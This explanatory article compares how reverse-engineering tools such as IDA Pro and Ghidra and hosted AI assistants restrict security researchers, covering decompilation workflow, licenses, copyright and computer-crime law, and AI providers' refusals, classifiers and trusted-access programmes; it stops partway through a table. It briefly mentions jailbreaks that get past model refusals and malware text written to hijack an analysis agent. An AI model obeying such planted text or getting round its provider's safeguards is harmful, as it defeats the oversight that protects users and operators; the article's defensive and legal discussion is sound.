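# Reverse-Engineering Tools and AI Assistants: How the Restrictions on Security Researchers Compare

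## What reverse-engineering tools and AI assistants do, and how defenders use them

Reverse engineering software means finding out what a program does, and how, without its source code. Security researchers do it to analyze malware, to check products whose makers publish no code, and to find vulnerabilities, which are flaws that someone could use to make software do what its owner does not allow. For decades their main tools have been disassemblers and decompilers, which translate compiled programs into a form people can read. In the last few years researchers have also used AI assistants, which are language models that a company offers as a chat service, a programming interface, or an agent that operates other software.

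Reverse-engineering tools and AI assistants come with very different restrictions. IDA Pro and Ghidra, the best-known reverse-engineering tools, process any program the user opens, and the user never has to explain why. The companies behind the leading AI assistants screen security requests and limit some abilities to users whose identity and work they have checked. Whether that difference makes sense depends a good deal on what each kind of tool contributes to a researcher's work.

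### What compiling removes and what the tools recover

Programmers write source code in a language such as C, with names, comments and indentation that help other people follow it. A compiler turns this text into a binary, the sequence of machine instructions that a processor runs. The compiler drops the comments and most of the names because the processor doesn't need them. It also drops the declared types, which record, for example, whether a stretch of memory holds a date or a piece of text. It turns loops and conditions into comparisons and jumps.

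A small invented function shows the loss. It copies a piece of text into 16 bytes of memory that the programmer has set aside (a "buffer") and displays the text as a label. In C, a zero byte marks the end of a text, so the function adds one after copying.

```c
#define LABEL_SIZE 16

int set_label(const char *input)
{
    char label[LABEL_SIZE];
    size_t length = strlen(input);

    if (length > LABEL_SIZE)
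        return -1;               /* too long, reject it */
    memcpy(label, input, length);
    label[length] = '\0';        /* mark the end of the text */
    return show_label(label);
}
```

It also contains a mistake, which is easy to read past.

A disassembler converts each machine instruction in a binary into a short readable code. The output is accurate but very long, and only someone who knows the processor's language can follow it. A decompiler reconstructs approximate source code, with recognizable conditions, loops and function calls. *Introduction to Decompilation vs. Disassembly*, published by Hex-Rays, the company that makes IDA Pro, puts decompiled text at a fifth to a tenth of the length of disassembly. By its figures, a typical program yields 5 to 100 megabytes of disassembly, which would take weeks or months to analyze completely, while the decompiled version is about the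 size of a thick book. A single line that divides a number by two can become 20 or 30 instructions. These are a vendor's estimates about its own product, but decompiled code is clearly shorter than disassembly.

From the binary of the function above, a decompiler would produce roughly this:

```c
int sub_401A30(char *a1)
{
  size_t v2;
  char v3[16];

  v2 = strlen(a1);
  if ( v2 > 0x10 )
    return -1;
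  memcpy(v3, a1, v2);
  v3[v2] = 0;
  return sub_4019C0(v3);
}
```

The logic is all there, but the comments are gone, `label` has become `v3`, and the function's name is now a placeholder built from its address in memory. `LABEL_SIZE` has become `0x10`, which is 16 in the base-16 notation these tools usually use. The names `strlen` and `memcpy` survive because the tool can often identify standard library functions. The decompiler inferred the 16 in `v3[16]` from how the program lays out its memory, and it can get such sizes wrong.

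### IDA Pro and Ghidra

IDA Pro, a commercial product from the Belgian company Hex-Rays, combines a disassembler, a decompiler and a debugger, which runs a program step by step while the analyst watches its memory. The current version is 9.5. Hex-Rays' product page, *Understand what a binary does*, lists more than 70 processor families, from desktop chips to the controllers in cars. Much of the tool's value is in record-keeping. IDA stores every name and comment the analyst adds, and it keeps cross-references, which are lists of all the places that use a given function or piece of data. It also matches code against signatures of known library functions and a shared database called Lumina, so analysts don't have to work out routines that have already been identified.

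Ghidra comes from the research directorate of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which released it free of charge in 2019. It does most of what IDA does, including disassembly, decompilation, graphs of a program's structure, and scripts for repetitive work. NSA's leaflet *GHIDRA* says the agency built the tool to analyze malicious code and better understand potential vulnerabilities in networks and systems. According to the project page, NSA's *Ghidra*, the agency has published the source code with build instructions, so anyone can read and change it. Development continues, and the change history from Ghidra (2026) lists version 12.1 in May, with additions to the debugger among other changes.

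### How a defender looks for a flaw

Analysts almost never read a whole binary, as Hex-Rays' documentation states, so they start by choosing the part where a mistake would matter most. This is usually code that handles outside data, such as a file someone sends or a network message. The first choice is often wrong. In Calif's *Using IDA to Find Bugs in IDA (with Claude)*, for example, a researcher had an AI model examine one group of components with little success, then redirected it to another.

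Next the analyst finds the relevant functions. Error messages, other text in the binary, and calls to well-known library functions give hints, and cross-references lead from those hints to the code. A defender checking how a program copies text might list every place that calls `memcpy`, including `sub_401A30`.

The analyst then recovers names and types, which is slow. They work out that `v2` is a length and `v3` a text buffer, rename both, and correct the size if the decompiler got it wrong. Each new name makes the surrounding functions a little easier to read. This step takes up a lot of the labor in reverse engineering, which *SoK* (Hu, Fu et al., 2025), a survey of language models in this field, describes as labor-intensive and dependent on substantial expertise.

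With the names in place, the analyst can form a hypothesis. The function rejects texts longer than 16 characters, so a text of exactly 16 passes the check. Those characters fill the entire buffer, positions 0 to 15, and the closing zero is written to position 16, one byte past the end. Texts of 15 characters or fewer fit, so ordinary testing could miss the problem for years.

To confirm the suspected flaw, the defender runs the program on an isolated machine under a debugger, supplies a 16-character label, and checks whether the byte after the buffer changes. This test rules out many suspected flaws. For example, another function may already have cut every label to ten characters, or the buffer may be larger than the decompiler showed.

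If the flaw is real, the defender judges its severity by considering who can supply the text and what the program keeps in the overwritten byte. Overwriting unused padding has no effect, but overwriting part of a value that the program needs may cause the program to misbehave or crash. Many organizations score severity from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System.

The researcher sends the report privately to the maker. It names the affected version and function, and usually includes a proof of concept, the smallest input that shows the flaw. The researcher then waits to publish until a fix is out or an agreed period, often 90 days, has passed. An attacker would do much the same work with the same tools up to confirming the flaw, so reporting it is the first step that clearly distinguishes the defender from the attacker.

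In this case the fix is a single character in the source code, which leaves room for the closing zero:

```c
    if (length >= LABEL_SIZE)
        return -1;
```

Finally, the defender checks the patch, which requires reverse engineering again because the maker normally ships a new binary without source code. The analyst decompiles the new version, compares it with the old one, and looks for the changed condition, which might now read `v2 > 0xF`, so that sixteen characters no longer pass.

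### Other defensive work

Reverse engineering has uses beyond finding flaws. *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), the French institute EURECOM's summary of its study with Arizona State University and the University of Padua, lists malware analysis, audits, digital forensics, and the verification of critical systems that come without source code. It also lists what it calls the dark side of the craft, cracking, which uses the same techniques to remove license checks and copy protection.

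Malware analysts study hostile programs to learn what they steal, which servers they contact and how to recognize them elsewhere. Incident responders apply the same skills under time pressure. When a company finds an unknown file on its machines, it needs to learn what the file did there to decide which systems to disconnect and which passwords to change. A third use, which gets less attention, is examining equipment that hospitals, factories and utilities still run after its maker has closed down or stopped issuing updates. Nobody else is going to audit that software, and if a flaw turns up, the owner may have to study the binary to find a workaround.

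### How an assistant joins the work

The simplest way to use an assistant is to copy a function from the decompiler and paste it into a chat window with a question. This works well for a function as short as `sub_401A30`. It works poorly on real programs, because the answer is often in a function several calls away, and the analyst has to find and paste each one by hand.

Plugins removed the pasting. Richards (2023), in *Harnessing Large Language Models*, a conference talk, already listed Gepetto for IDA Pro and G-3PO for Ghidra, both of which send decompiled code to a language model and bring back explanatory comments. Later plugins keep some memory of the session. VirusTotal (2025), a malware-scanning service, updated its IDA plugin so that a new query can build on earlier answers and on the analyst's corrections to them. When the EURECOM team and its partners surveyed 153 practitioners,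 the most common requests were to summarize a function, to rename things, and to explain a known algorithm. All of these belong to the slow middle of the workflow. (How much time the help saves, and for whom, is a separate question with its own experiments.)

The larger change came with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to other software. MCP lets the model request the next function itself, whereas with a plugin the analyst selects a function and asks about it. A small program called an MCP server gives the model a list of available actions with descriptions, such as decompiling a function, listing the places that call it, or renaming a variable. The user types a request into a client, such as a code editor, which passes it to the model along with the list. The model chooses an action, the server has IDA or Ghidra carry it out, and the result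 goes back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. *Claude Code skills for IDA*, a forum post on Hex-Rays' site, points out that new names and comments show up directly in the analyst's window.

### Talos' test on a piece of malware

*Using LLM as a Reverse Engineering Sidekick*, published in 2025 by Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, describes such a setup. Talos connected IDA Pro to two models in turn. One was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ran on the company's own computers. The other was Devstral, which anyone can download, and which Talos ran on a desktop PC with a 16-gigabyte graphics card. The test file was an old sample of the malware IcedID with about 37 functions. Human analysts had documented it thoroughly in Lumina, so Talos could compare the models' function names with the analysts'.

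Each model received the same three tasks.

| Task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, hosted | Devstral, on Talos' own PC |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the program from its entry point | $2.91, 18 minutes, 13 functions analyzed | no fee, 23 minutes, 4 functions |
| Explain one particular function | $1.09, 4 minutes, 1 function | no fee, 18 minutes, 4 functions |
| Name all functions still unnamed | $13.24, 11 minutes, 20 functions | no fee, 46 minutes, 30 functions, after several restarts |

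Both models gave functions names close to those the human analysts chose. Inside the functions, however, the hosted model gave variables sensible names and commented on what the code did, while the local one left many placeholders such as `v15` and tended to stop after about a dozen functions. Talos attributes the difference largely to memory. Every request includes the tool descriptions and the output of earlier steps, so even a simple query can reach several hundred thousand tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). The PC could handle 100,000 at a tolerable speed.

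The test is small, and Talos concedes that both models may have encountered analyses of this well-known sample in training. Both models also date from the first half of 2025, so the prices and the size of the gap are out of date, though the division of labor is less dated. Talos called the file "unknown" in its instructions because a model given the word "malicious" then labeled every function malicious. The first task hinted at its purpose by ending with a request to judge whether the file was malicious. The other two gave no indication of what the work was for, and both models carried them out. A filter that judges purpose from the wording of a request would have had little evidence to use in those two tasks.

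### From helper to operator

Vendors now supply what Talos had to assemble from community parts. Hex-Rays offers an official MCP server for IDA that is free, open source and works with any company's model. It can join an analyst's open session or run IDA in the background without a window, as Hex-Rays' *Agentic IDA with idalib* explains. The rival tool Binary Ninja (2026) shipped its own server with version 6.0 in September. An open-source project that links coding agents to Ghidra, IDA and a third tool, Hopper, has collected over 200,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to InfoQ's *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (2026). That is a lot of interest for a specialist field, though stars measure interest more than use.

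In Hex-Rays' *LLMs Have Reshaped How We Think About Decompilation and Collaboration*, a member of the competitive hacking team Shellphish describes the 2026 qualifying round for the DEF CON hacking contest. Everyone in the room had OpenAI's coding agent Codex open instead of a decompiler, and Codex was operating IDA Pro. The humans suggested directions, threw out proofs of concept that did not work, and repaired the agents' tools. In the team's early experiments, a single agent could fully reverse-engineer most of the binaries found on an ordinary system. But malware, unlike a contest puzzle, has no known solution. *Pay Attention to the Clue*, a 2025 Black Hat talk abstract, argues that without an answer key, analysts have to trace each step by which the model reached its conclusion.

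In *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips*, Zeltser (2026) says that an AI agent may plan the analysis, run the tools and interpret their output, but that the analyst always verifies the findings and is responsible for the conclusions. The agent should also run inside the isolated lab, because a malware sample can contain text written to hijack the agent. IDA and Ghidra don't have this weakness because they don't treat text in a binary as instructions.

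### One session, two sets of restrictions

The reverse-engineering tool and the AI model are separate programs and often run in different places. According to Vector35's *Reasons for a Service-Based Product*, Sidekick, an assistant for Binary Ninja, keeps its notes and indexes on the user's machine but sends fragments of decompiled code to a remote service that runs the model. Hex-Rays' *IDA Chat plugin* similarly adds a chat panel to IDA and uses Claude to answer questions.

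Suppose a defender decompiles the label function in IDA, which will decompile any code. The defender then asks the model whether the length check is correct, which sends the question and the code to the model's provider. The provider can log the request. A separate filter can also block the answer, unless the defender belongs to a program that loosens the filter for approved users. If no answer comes, the defender can still use IDA and continue the analysis by hand.

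Reverse-engineering tools and AI assistants can both send code to someone else's server. IDA's free and home editions, for example, use decompilers that run in the cloud. The difference is that a decompiler translates the code it receives, whereas the provider of a hosted model can assess each request before the user gets a reply.

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model such as Devstral and run it locally, so no provider sees or filters the requests. The model may still refuse some requests because of how its developer trained it. Defenders also have a reason to run models locally that is unrelated to filters, because Talos notes that sending a client's file to a hosted model may break confidentiality rules. However, local models are usually less capable. TrustedSec's *Large Workflows with Local LLMs* lists cleaning up malware code in Ghidra as a job for a local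 model, but warns that some of the jobs on its list benefit heavily from larger models, which need expensive hardware. Defenders who want the strongest help therefore tend to use a hosted model and are subject to its provider's rules.

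## Licenses, sales terms and laws that govern reverse-engineering tools

A defender who decompiles a program has accepted the tool's license and, with a paid copy of IDA, a sales contract. Copyright law, computer-crime law and the analyzed program's own license determine what the defender may do to that program. These rules apply equally whether the defender uses Ghidra, IDA or a text editor.

### Ghidra's license and release

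NSA distributes Ghidra under the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source license. Anyone may use, change, redistribute or sell the software for any purpose, and the copyright permission is irrevocable. Most of the conditions apply to people who redistribute copies, who must include the license text and mark any files they changed. Some portions have no US copyright because the government created them, but NSA asks users in its notice file to treat the whole project as if the license covered it.

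Before its public release, Ghidra had moved from classified status into use by military analysts and contractors, according to CyberScoop's *NSA puts ‘Ghidra,’ its reverse-engineering tool for malware*. NSA (2019) said it was offering the tool to everyone to make network defenders more efficient, help people starting security careers, and improve teaching. The agency also stood to benefit, since it could hire people who already knew Ghidra. The announcement does not discuss attackers, who could download the tool just as easily.

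Users can download Ghidra without paying, creating an account or proving their identity. NSA's *Four Years Later* (2023) reports over a million public downloads. People had used Ghidra on Wi-Fi routers, car electronics and voting machines, and New Hampshire used it in the forensic analysis of a 2020 state election contest.

The closest thing to a restriction on what Ghidra may be used for is a notice in NSA's leaflet, which describes the tool as designed solely for lawful reverse engineering and makes users solely responsible for judging whether their use is appropriate. JetBrains' *License Agreement for dotPeek*, a decompiler, goes slightly further. It requires users to make sure, before they decompile a program, that the program's license does not prohibit it.

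### What IDA's license restricts

IDA comes in several editions, which differ in price, in the processors they cover and in whether the decompiler runs on the user's machine. Hex-Rays listed these in November 2026:

| Edition | Price per year | Decompilers | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDA Free | free | 2, in the cloud, PC processors only | non-commercial |
| IDA Home | $365 | 11, in the cloud | non-commercial |
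| IDA Pro Essential | from €1,099 | 2 of one family, in the cloud | commercial |
| IDA Pro Expert | from €4,999 | 2, 4 or 6, local | commercial |
| IDA Pro Ultimate | from €8,599 | all, local | commercial |
| IDA Pro Headless | no list price | all, local | automated systems and products |

Teachers and students can get a free classroom edition or a discount of about 70 percent on IDA Pro. Since September 30, 2024, Hex-Rays has sold only subscriptions (Hex-Rays, *IDA Home*), so a new customer who stops paying loses the tool. Customers with older perpetual licenses can keep using the version they bought.

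Most of the restrictions in Hex-Rays' *End User License Agreement* protect this price list. A named user may install IDA on up to three physical computers and may not share it. Customers may not offer IDA as a hosted service, and competitors may not use it at all. Nobody may use IDA or its output to train an AI model that would replace it, but users may train a malware detector on their own results. The rule on bug bounties, which are payments that companies offer for reported flaws, also protects the price list. A hobbyist with IDA Home may take part as long as bounties are not their main source of income, regardless of how dangerous the flaws are.

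The agreement lets a licensed user have an AI agent operate IDA through the official interfaces for that user's own benefit. The customer needs the Headless edition if the agent processes binaries for other people or works at a scale no single person could manage. Hex-Rays limits how much automated analysis a license covers, but it applies the same limits whether the agent is looking for malware or exploitable flaws.

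A few clauses do restrict what customers may use IDA for. They may not use it in a way that breaks any applicable law or violates someone else's rights, or for purposes that export or sanctions law prohibits, including work on weapons of mass destruction. The license also excludes citizens and residents of embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea, and the educational license excludes military institutions. If Hex-Rays has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, it can immediately end the customer's right to use the software.

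IDA's contract forbids unlawful use, but Ghidra's Apache license does not. Neither forbids writing an exploit or requires users to record why they opened a file.

### Checks on people who buy IDA

Hex-Rays is far stricter about whom it sells to. In its sales terms, the company says it screens potential customers because of the "confidential and sensitive nature" of its products and may refuse a license. Even if a customer accepts a quote, Hex-Rays is not bound until it issues the license.

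Checking buyers is an older practice than the current AI safeguards. Hex-Rays' *Create an account*, an order page from 2024 or earlier, warned that the company routinely checked would-be buyers and might refuse some. The company required the real name and email address of the person who would use a named license. It delivered only IDA Home to free email accounts. An older Hex-Rays privacy policy said the company "may ask" for a passport or another identity document.

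Hex-Rays now routinely screens its customers, and a paid license stays inactive until the customer passes (*License Activation*). Under its *Privacy Notice* (2026), last edited in June, an individual buyer must submit an identity document and complete a facial comparison with Sumsub, an outside verification company. The buyer can refuse consent to the biometric part, but Hex-Rays may then be unable to activate the license. For companies, Hex-Rays searches commercial databases as due diligence and may ask further questions, including about political affiliation. It keeps the screening information for five years. Hex-Rays requires an account for IDA Free.

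According to the privacy notice, these checks are mainly for complying with export law and sanctions, but also for serving only "trusted customers" and so preventing misuse and illegal activity. A defender who objects to showing a passport to an AI company would face the same requirement when buying the leading commercial decompiler. The timing differs, though, because Hex-Rays verifies the buyer before the work starts. Its procedure for individuals does not include a question about which program they will analyze.

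It is unknown how many buyers are refused, since none of these documents gives a refusal rate or a named case. Hex-Rays does not promise to explain a refusal. Anyone it turns away can start using Ghidra the same day, so a refusal does less harm to honest buyers but also does less to stop dishonest ones.

### What the vendors can see and block

Ghidra runs on the user's machine and doesn't send binaries to an NSA service. Rob Joyce, who presented it for NSA at its launch, said it had no backdoor and that security researchers would be the last community on whom to try planting one, according to Security Affairs' *NSA releases the source code of the GHIDRA reverse engineering framework*. Researchers can check his claim against the source code, which was made public a month later, on April 4, according to NSA's *Attention Ghidra Users* (2019).

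The data Hex-Rays collects from IDA users depends on the edition. It collects no usage data from paid licenses. From IDA Free it collects anonymous technical data, which it says excludes the contents, names, hashes and file paths of the binaries. The license allows customers to use the software disconnected from any network, and someone with local decompilers can do the whole analysis offline.

The cloud decompilers send code to Hex-Rays. The company's help page, *Which information does IDA share with cloud services?*, states that Hex-Rays keeps no data once decompilation is finished. Between decompilations, the Essential edition connects only to check for updates each week and, if the user has switched it on, to use Lumina, a database of known functions, according to Hex-Rays' *Does an IDA Pro Essential license connect to your cloud server*. Hex-Rays' *Lumina* explains that a user who asks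 the database for names sends it checksums, which are short numbers computed from each function. A user who contributes to Lumina also sends function names, types and comments, according to Hex-Rays. Comments can reveal a good deal about a confidential project.

The license gives Hex-Rays more power over this data than its help pages suggest it uses. The company may review what customers submit to check that they follow the agreement, and may remove data that violates it. The sales terms also require customers to give Hex-Rays information and access to their systems on request, so that it can verify compliance. These rights cover data that reaches Hex-Rays and audits after the fact. The published terms do not describe any filter that checks a binary and blocks its decompilation.

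IDA's optional Assist add-on sends its language-model requests directly to the AI provider the user selects. Hex-Rays does not receive or store them.

### Copyright and locked programs in the United States

Most of a researcher's legal risk has little to do with the tool's license. A guide for security researchers from the Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2024) covers eight areas of US law, including copyright, contract, trade secrets, defamation and export controls.

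Loading a program into a decompiler copies it, and copying normally requires the copyright owner's permission. US courts have treated such copies as fair use in some situations. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a federal appeals court ruled for Accolade, which had disassembled Sega's games to learn how to make its own cartridges run on Sega's console. Copying was the only way to reach functional details that copyright does not protect, and Accolade had a legitimate reason to want them. Fair use depends on the facts of each case, so a researcher with a good argument may still have to defend it in court.

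Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 separately bans "circumvention", which means getting past a technical measure, such as encryption, that controls access to a copyrighted work. An analyst who decompiles the 16-byte label function from the earlier example circumvents nothing if the maker ships the program unprotected. But if the analyst has to break the maker's encryption to read the function, section 1201 applies, even if copying the code would be fair use. A court can award damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, and willful violations for commercial gain are crimes.

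Section 1201(f) of the statute covers reverse engineering. It lets someone who lawfully has the right to use a program circumvent its protection for the sole purpose of finding the elements needed to make another, independently created program work with it. The information must not already be readily available. This helps a company that wants to build a compatible product, but does little for someone looking for vulnerabilities. Section 1201(j) covers security testing and requires authorization from the owner or operator of the computer.

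Researchers therefore rely mainly on a temporary exemption. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Copyright Office, decides which uses to exempt from the ban on circumvention. The Librarian granted the first broad exemption for security research in 2015 and most recently renewed it in 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). It covers "good-faith security research" on a lawfully acquired device, or on a computer whose owner or operator has given permission. The researcher's sole purpose must be to test, investigate or correct a flaw. The work must take place in an environment designed to avoid harm, and the results must be used primarily to make such devices or their users safer. Researchers can still be liable under other laws.

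The exemption also doesn't apply to tools. Section 1201 separately bans trafficking in products that are primarily designed for circumvention, have only limited commercial value for anything else, or are marketed for circumvention, and the Librarian of Congress can't make exceptions to that ban. A general decompiler is safe enough, because its main use is to translate code that the analyst can already read. A program written to break one manufacturer's encryption is riskier, even if a researcher wrote it for exempt work. The cryptographer Matthew Green challenged section 1201 as a violation of free speech, but a federal appeals court rejected his broad challenge in August 2024.

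### The 2024 decision on AI research

In the 2024 round, researchers asked for a new exemption to test generative AI models for bias, discrimination and other harmful behavior, which is often called red-teaming. They wanted to do this work without the risk that a provider would treat their methods as circumvention. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that the Copyright Office has to consult, supported the request, as did the Justice Department's computer-crime section.

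The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended against the proposed exemption for AI security research. According to Mondaq's *Final Rule on DMCA Grants Circumvention Exemptions*, the Office concluded that the problems came mainly from third parties' control over their online platforms, not from copyright law. For example, if a provider closes a researcher's account, an exemption from section 1201 does not reopen it. In IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the decision was not a judgment on the research itself, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201."

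That reasoning is sound within its limits. Researchers who study a device they own already have the program, so a change in the law helps them mainly by removing legal risk. Research on a hosted model also requires the provider's continued cooperation, which no copyright exemption can supply.

The U.S. Copyright Office opened its tenth round of review of the exemptions in 2026. Petitions were due by August 24, and the Office issued its notice of proposed rulemaking on October 28. Renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

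### Decompilation under European law

Article 6 of the EU's Software Directive, whose current version dates from 2009, lets a person with the right to use a program decompile it without the owner's consent if this is indispensable for making an independently created program work with it. The person may decompile only the necessary parts, and may not use the findings for other purposes or to write a substantially similar program. Compatibility is also the permitted purpose under section 1201(f).

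Two other provisions are closer to security work. Article 5(3) lets a lawful user observe, study and test how a program works while running it, in order to learn the ideas behind it. Debugging may fit this description better than decompiling does. Article 5(1) lets a lawful purchaser do what is necessary to use the program as intended, including correcting errors, unless the contract specifically provides otherwise.

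The EU's Court of Justice widened the second route in *Top System v. Belgium* (2021). A Belgian government recruitment office had decompiled software to switch off a faulty function, and the supplier sued. The court held that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors that affect its operation, without meeting the stricter conditions that apply to decompiling for compatibility. A hospital that repairs a flaw in abandoned equipment would have a reasonable argument under this ruling. An independent researcher looking for unknown flaws in someone else's product has a weaker one, because there may be no malfunction to correct and the researcher may not intend to repair anything.

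### Contracts that forbid reverse engineering

Many software licenses prohibit decompilation. IDA's license, for example, bars customers from decompiling, disassembling or reverse engineering the decompiler, except where the law expressly permits it.

In the United States, a license clause that bans reverse engineering can override rights that copyright law would otherwise leave to the user. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), a federal appeals court enforced such a clause, although copyright law alone might have allowed the reverse engineering. In *Davidson v. Jung* (2005), another appeals court ruled against programmers who had reverse engineered a game company's online service to build an alternative. The court held that they had given up their fair-use defense by clicking to accept terms that forbade reverse engineering.

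EU law protects the user better on this point. Article 8 of the Software Directive voids any contract term that takes away the right to decompile for compatibility or to observe and test a running program. Error correction has less protection. The Court of Justice held in *Top System* that a contract may set conditions for it but may not rule it out altogether.

In practice, these license clauses mainly affect people who study legitimate products that they bought openly. They matter less to someone who analyzes a pirated copy or a piece of malware, and a malware author is unlikely to sue over license terms.

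### Computer-crime law and the 2022 Justice Department policy

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, punishes people who access a computer without authorization or go beyond the access they have. An analyst who takes apart a binary on their own computer rarely risks violating it. The risk begins when the analyst tests a suspected flaw on someone else's server.

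In May 2022 the Justice Department directed federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges when the evidence shows that a person did, and intended to do, good-faith security research. The department's definition, taken mostly from the copyright exemption, covers testing or correcting a flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used primarily to improve security. Under the policy, someone who finds flaws in order to extort the owners, for example, cannot avoid charges by calling this research.

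The policy does not stop private companies from suing or bind state prosecutors. Researchers can't enforce it in court, and the department can withdraw it without Congress. It also concerns security flaws, so someone testing a model for discrimination may fall outside it. The computer-crime section supported the AI exemption in 2024, which suggests that officials saw a gap there, but the Copyright Office refused the exemption, so the gap remained.

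Some European countries have since gone further and protected security researchers by law. In February 2023, Belgium, where Hex-Rays is based, began allowing people to look for flaws in Belgian systems without prior permission if they report them promptly, act without fraudulent intent and do no more than necessary. Portugal adopted a similar exception in December 2025. Both protections depend far more on how researchers behave than on which tools they use.

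### Laws aimed at the tools themselves

Several countries also punish people who make, supply or possess hacking tools. A ban on everything useful to an attacker would cover debuggers, network scanners and both of the decompilers discussed here, which also have legitimate uses. Legislators have therefore mostly made the offence depend on intent.

Many of these laws are modeled on Article 6 of the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, signed in Budapest in 2001. The article requires member states to criminalize producing, selling, obtaining, distributing or possessing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for computer crimes, if the person acts without right and intends someone to use it for such a crime. It explicitly excludes acts with another purpose, such as authorized testing or protecting a system. States may opt out of most of the article.

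The word "primarily" was a compromise, according to the convention's explanatory report. The drafters considered covering only tools designed exclusively for crime, but thought that prosecutors could then hardly ever prove a case. They also rejected covering every device, whatever its design. A prosecutor therefore has to prove both that the tool is mainly for committing crimes and that the person intended it to be used for one. The UN's cybercrime convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, takes the same approach.

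Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act, in force since 2008, relies more heavily on the person's state of mind. It covers any "article", including any program, whether or not it was designed for crime. A person commits an offense by making or supplying an article intending it to be used for computer misuse, or by obtaining one for that purpose. A supplier also commits an offense by believing that the article is *likely* to be used for computer misuse and supplying it anyway, even without wanting that to happen.

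That last rule worries people who publish security tools, since anyone who releases a popular one knows that some users will be criminals. Crown Prosecution Service guidance reduces the problem by directing prosecutors to consider whether the tool is widely available through legitimate channels, how many people have installed it, and whether it has a common lawful use. All three factors favor IDA and Ghidra. A new proof of concept for an unpatched flaw has a weaker case because it has few users and no sales history, so its author depends more on the circumstances of publication and on a prosecutor's judgment.

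Germany took the opposite approach and made the program's purpose part of the offense. Section 202c of the Criminal Code, added in 2007, punishes anyone who prepares to spy on or intercept data by producing, obtaining or distributing programs whose purpose is to do so. Security professionals feared that the law covered their everyday tools. The head of a security company, a university lecturer and a Linux user challenged it in the Federal Constitutional Court.

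In May 2009 the court declined to hear their complaints because the law did not cover what they were doing. It held that the law covers a program only if someone developed or modified it for criminal use and that intention shows outwardly, for instance in the program's design or in how its distributor promotes it. Dual-use tools therefore fall outside the law, even if they are suitable for crime. Real malware can fall within it, but a tester who obtains malware to check a client's systems with the client's consent is not preparing an offense.

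This clearly protects tools but gives less protection to the people who use them. In January 2024 a court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000 under the neighboring section 202a, which covers unauthorized access to data. The programmer had found a password in a program file from the company Modern Solution, used it to reach a database with the records of many online shoppers, and reported the exposure. A higher court in Aachen upheld the conviction that November. The offense was using the password, so the conviction did not require proof that the software used to read the file was illegal.

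Judges and prosecutors assess intent after the act, using evidence such as messages, payments, the choice of target and whether the person reported the flaw. Almost none of this evidence is visible in the code that an analyst loads into a decompiler. Assessing intent afterwards is one reason these laws can leave general-purpose tools unrestricted and still punish the people who misuse them, but it also means that many of those people are caught late or never.

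### How often the rules stop research

These texts establish what a researcher may risk, but they don't measure how many people avoid the work because of it. Court cases don't either, since they involve people who went ahead. Someone who reads a license and drops a project usually leaves no record. A survey that NTIA organized in 2016 gives a partial indication, with 60 percent of the researchers who responded naming the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor to disclose a flaw. But the survey predates the Justice Department's policy, and a researcher who avoids the vendor may still do the analysis and publish it. To estimate deterrence properly, someone would have to find abandoned projects and separate fear of a lawsuit from lack of time, money or interest.

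## The rules AI companies place on security work

Laws on hacking tools mostly judge a person's intent after the act, while AI companies try to judge it during the work, based on the wording of each request and what they know about the account. They use several layers of rules and filters. A defender whose request is blocked needs to know which layer blocked it, because rewording may be enough for one layer while another requires an application with proof of identity.

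### The layers a request meets

The first layer is the usage policy, a contract similar to the clause in IDA's license that forbids unlawful use. As of November 2026, OpenAI requires approved security users to agree not to compromise the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system. Dual-use work, which can serve attack as well as defense, breaks the policy if the user has malicious intent, lacks authorization or exceeds it. Computer-crime law makes a similar distinction. But a prompt rarely contains proof that a system's owner agreed to a test, so a provider can't enforce the authorization requirement well just by reading requests.

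Developers also train their models to decline some requests, and OpenAI began doing this specifically for cybersecurity with GPT-5.2, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). A refusal looks like any other reply, and the model often offers safer help instead. Users can sometimes get around it with a jailbreak, a prompt written to bypass safeguards. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent of requests and the stronger Astra refused 91.5 percent, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026).

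Classifiers are separate, usually smaller AI systems that check the main model's inputs and outputs. They can block a request before the model starts answering or cut off an answer partway through. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. Text inside a malware sample can therefore set off a classifier even when the analyst's question is harmless.

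When a classifier flags a request, the provider can reject it or fall back to a less capable model. Anthropic introduced this fallback with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. OpenAI also reroutes some requests to a less capable model to reduce the risk of abuse.

Providers also review accounts over time. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the rules for its programming interface (API), let the company temporarily suspend access to a model when suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. If a customer organization doesn't give each user a separate identifier, everyone in it can lose access. A company that sends all its customers' requests through one account without these identifiers could therefore lose service because of a single user's malware session. Customers who want access back before the seven-day suspension ends must contact support. With Astra, announced in September 2026, OpenAI also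 refuses a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher-risk.

The last layer is trusted access, which loosens some of these safeguards for people who have passed a check. Anthropic and OpenAI both warn approved users to expect some blocks anyway.

### Anthropic's four categories

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong classifiers on June 9, 2026, and gave Mythos, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of selected organizations. After Fable returned from a suspension at the start of July, Anthropic published the four categories its classifiers are meant to distinguish.

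| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, denial of service, sabotage of power or water systems, writing or modifying malware, evading antivirus software | Block |
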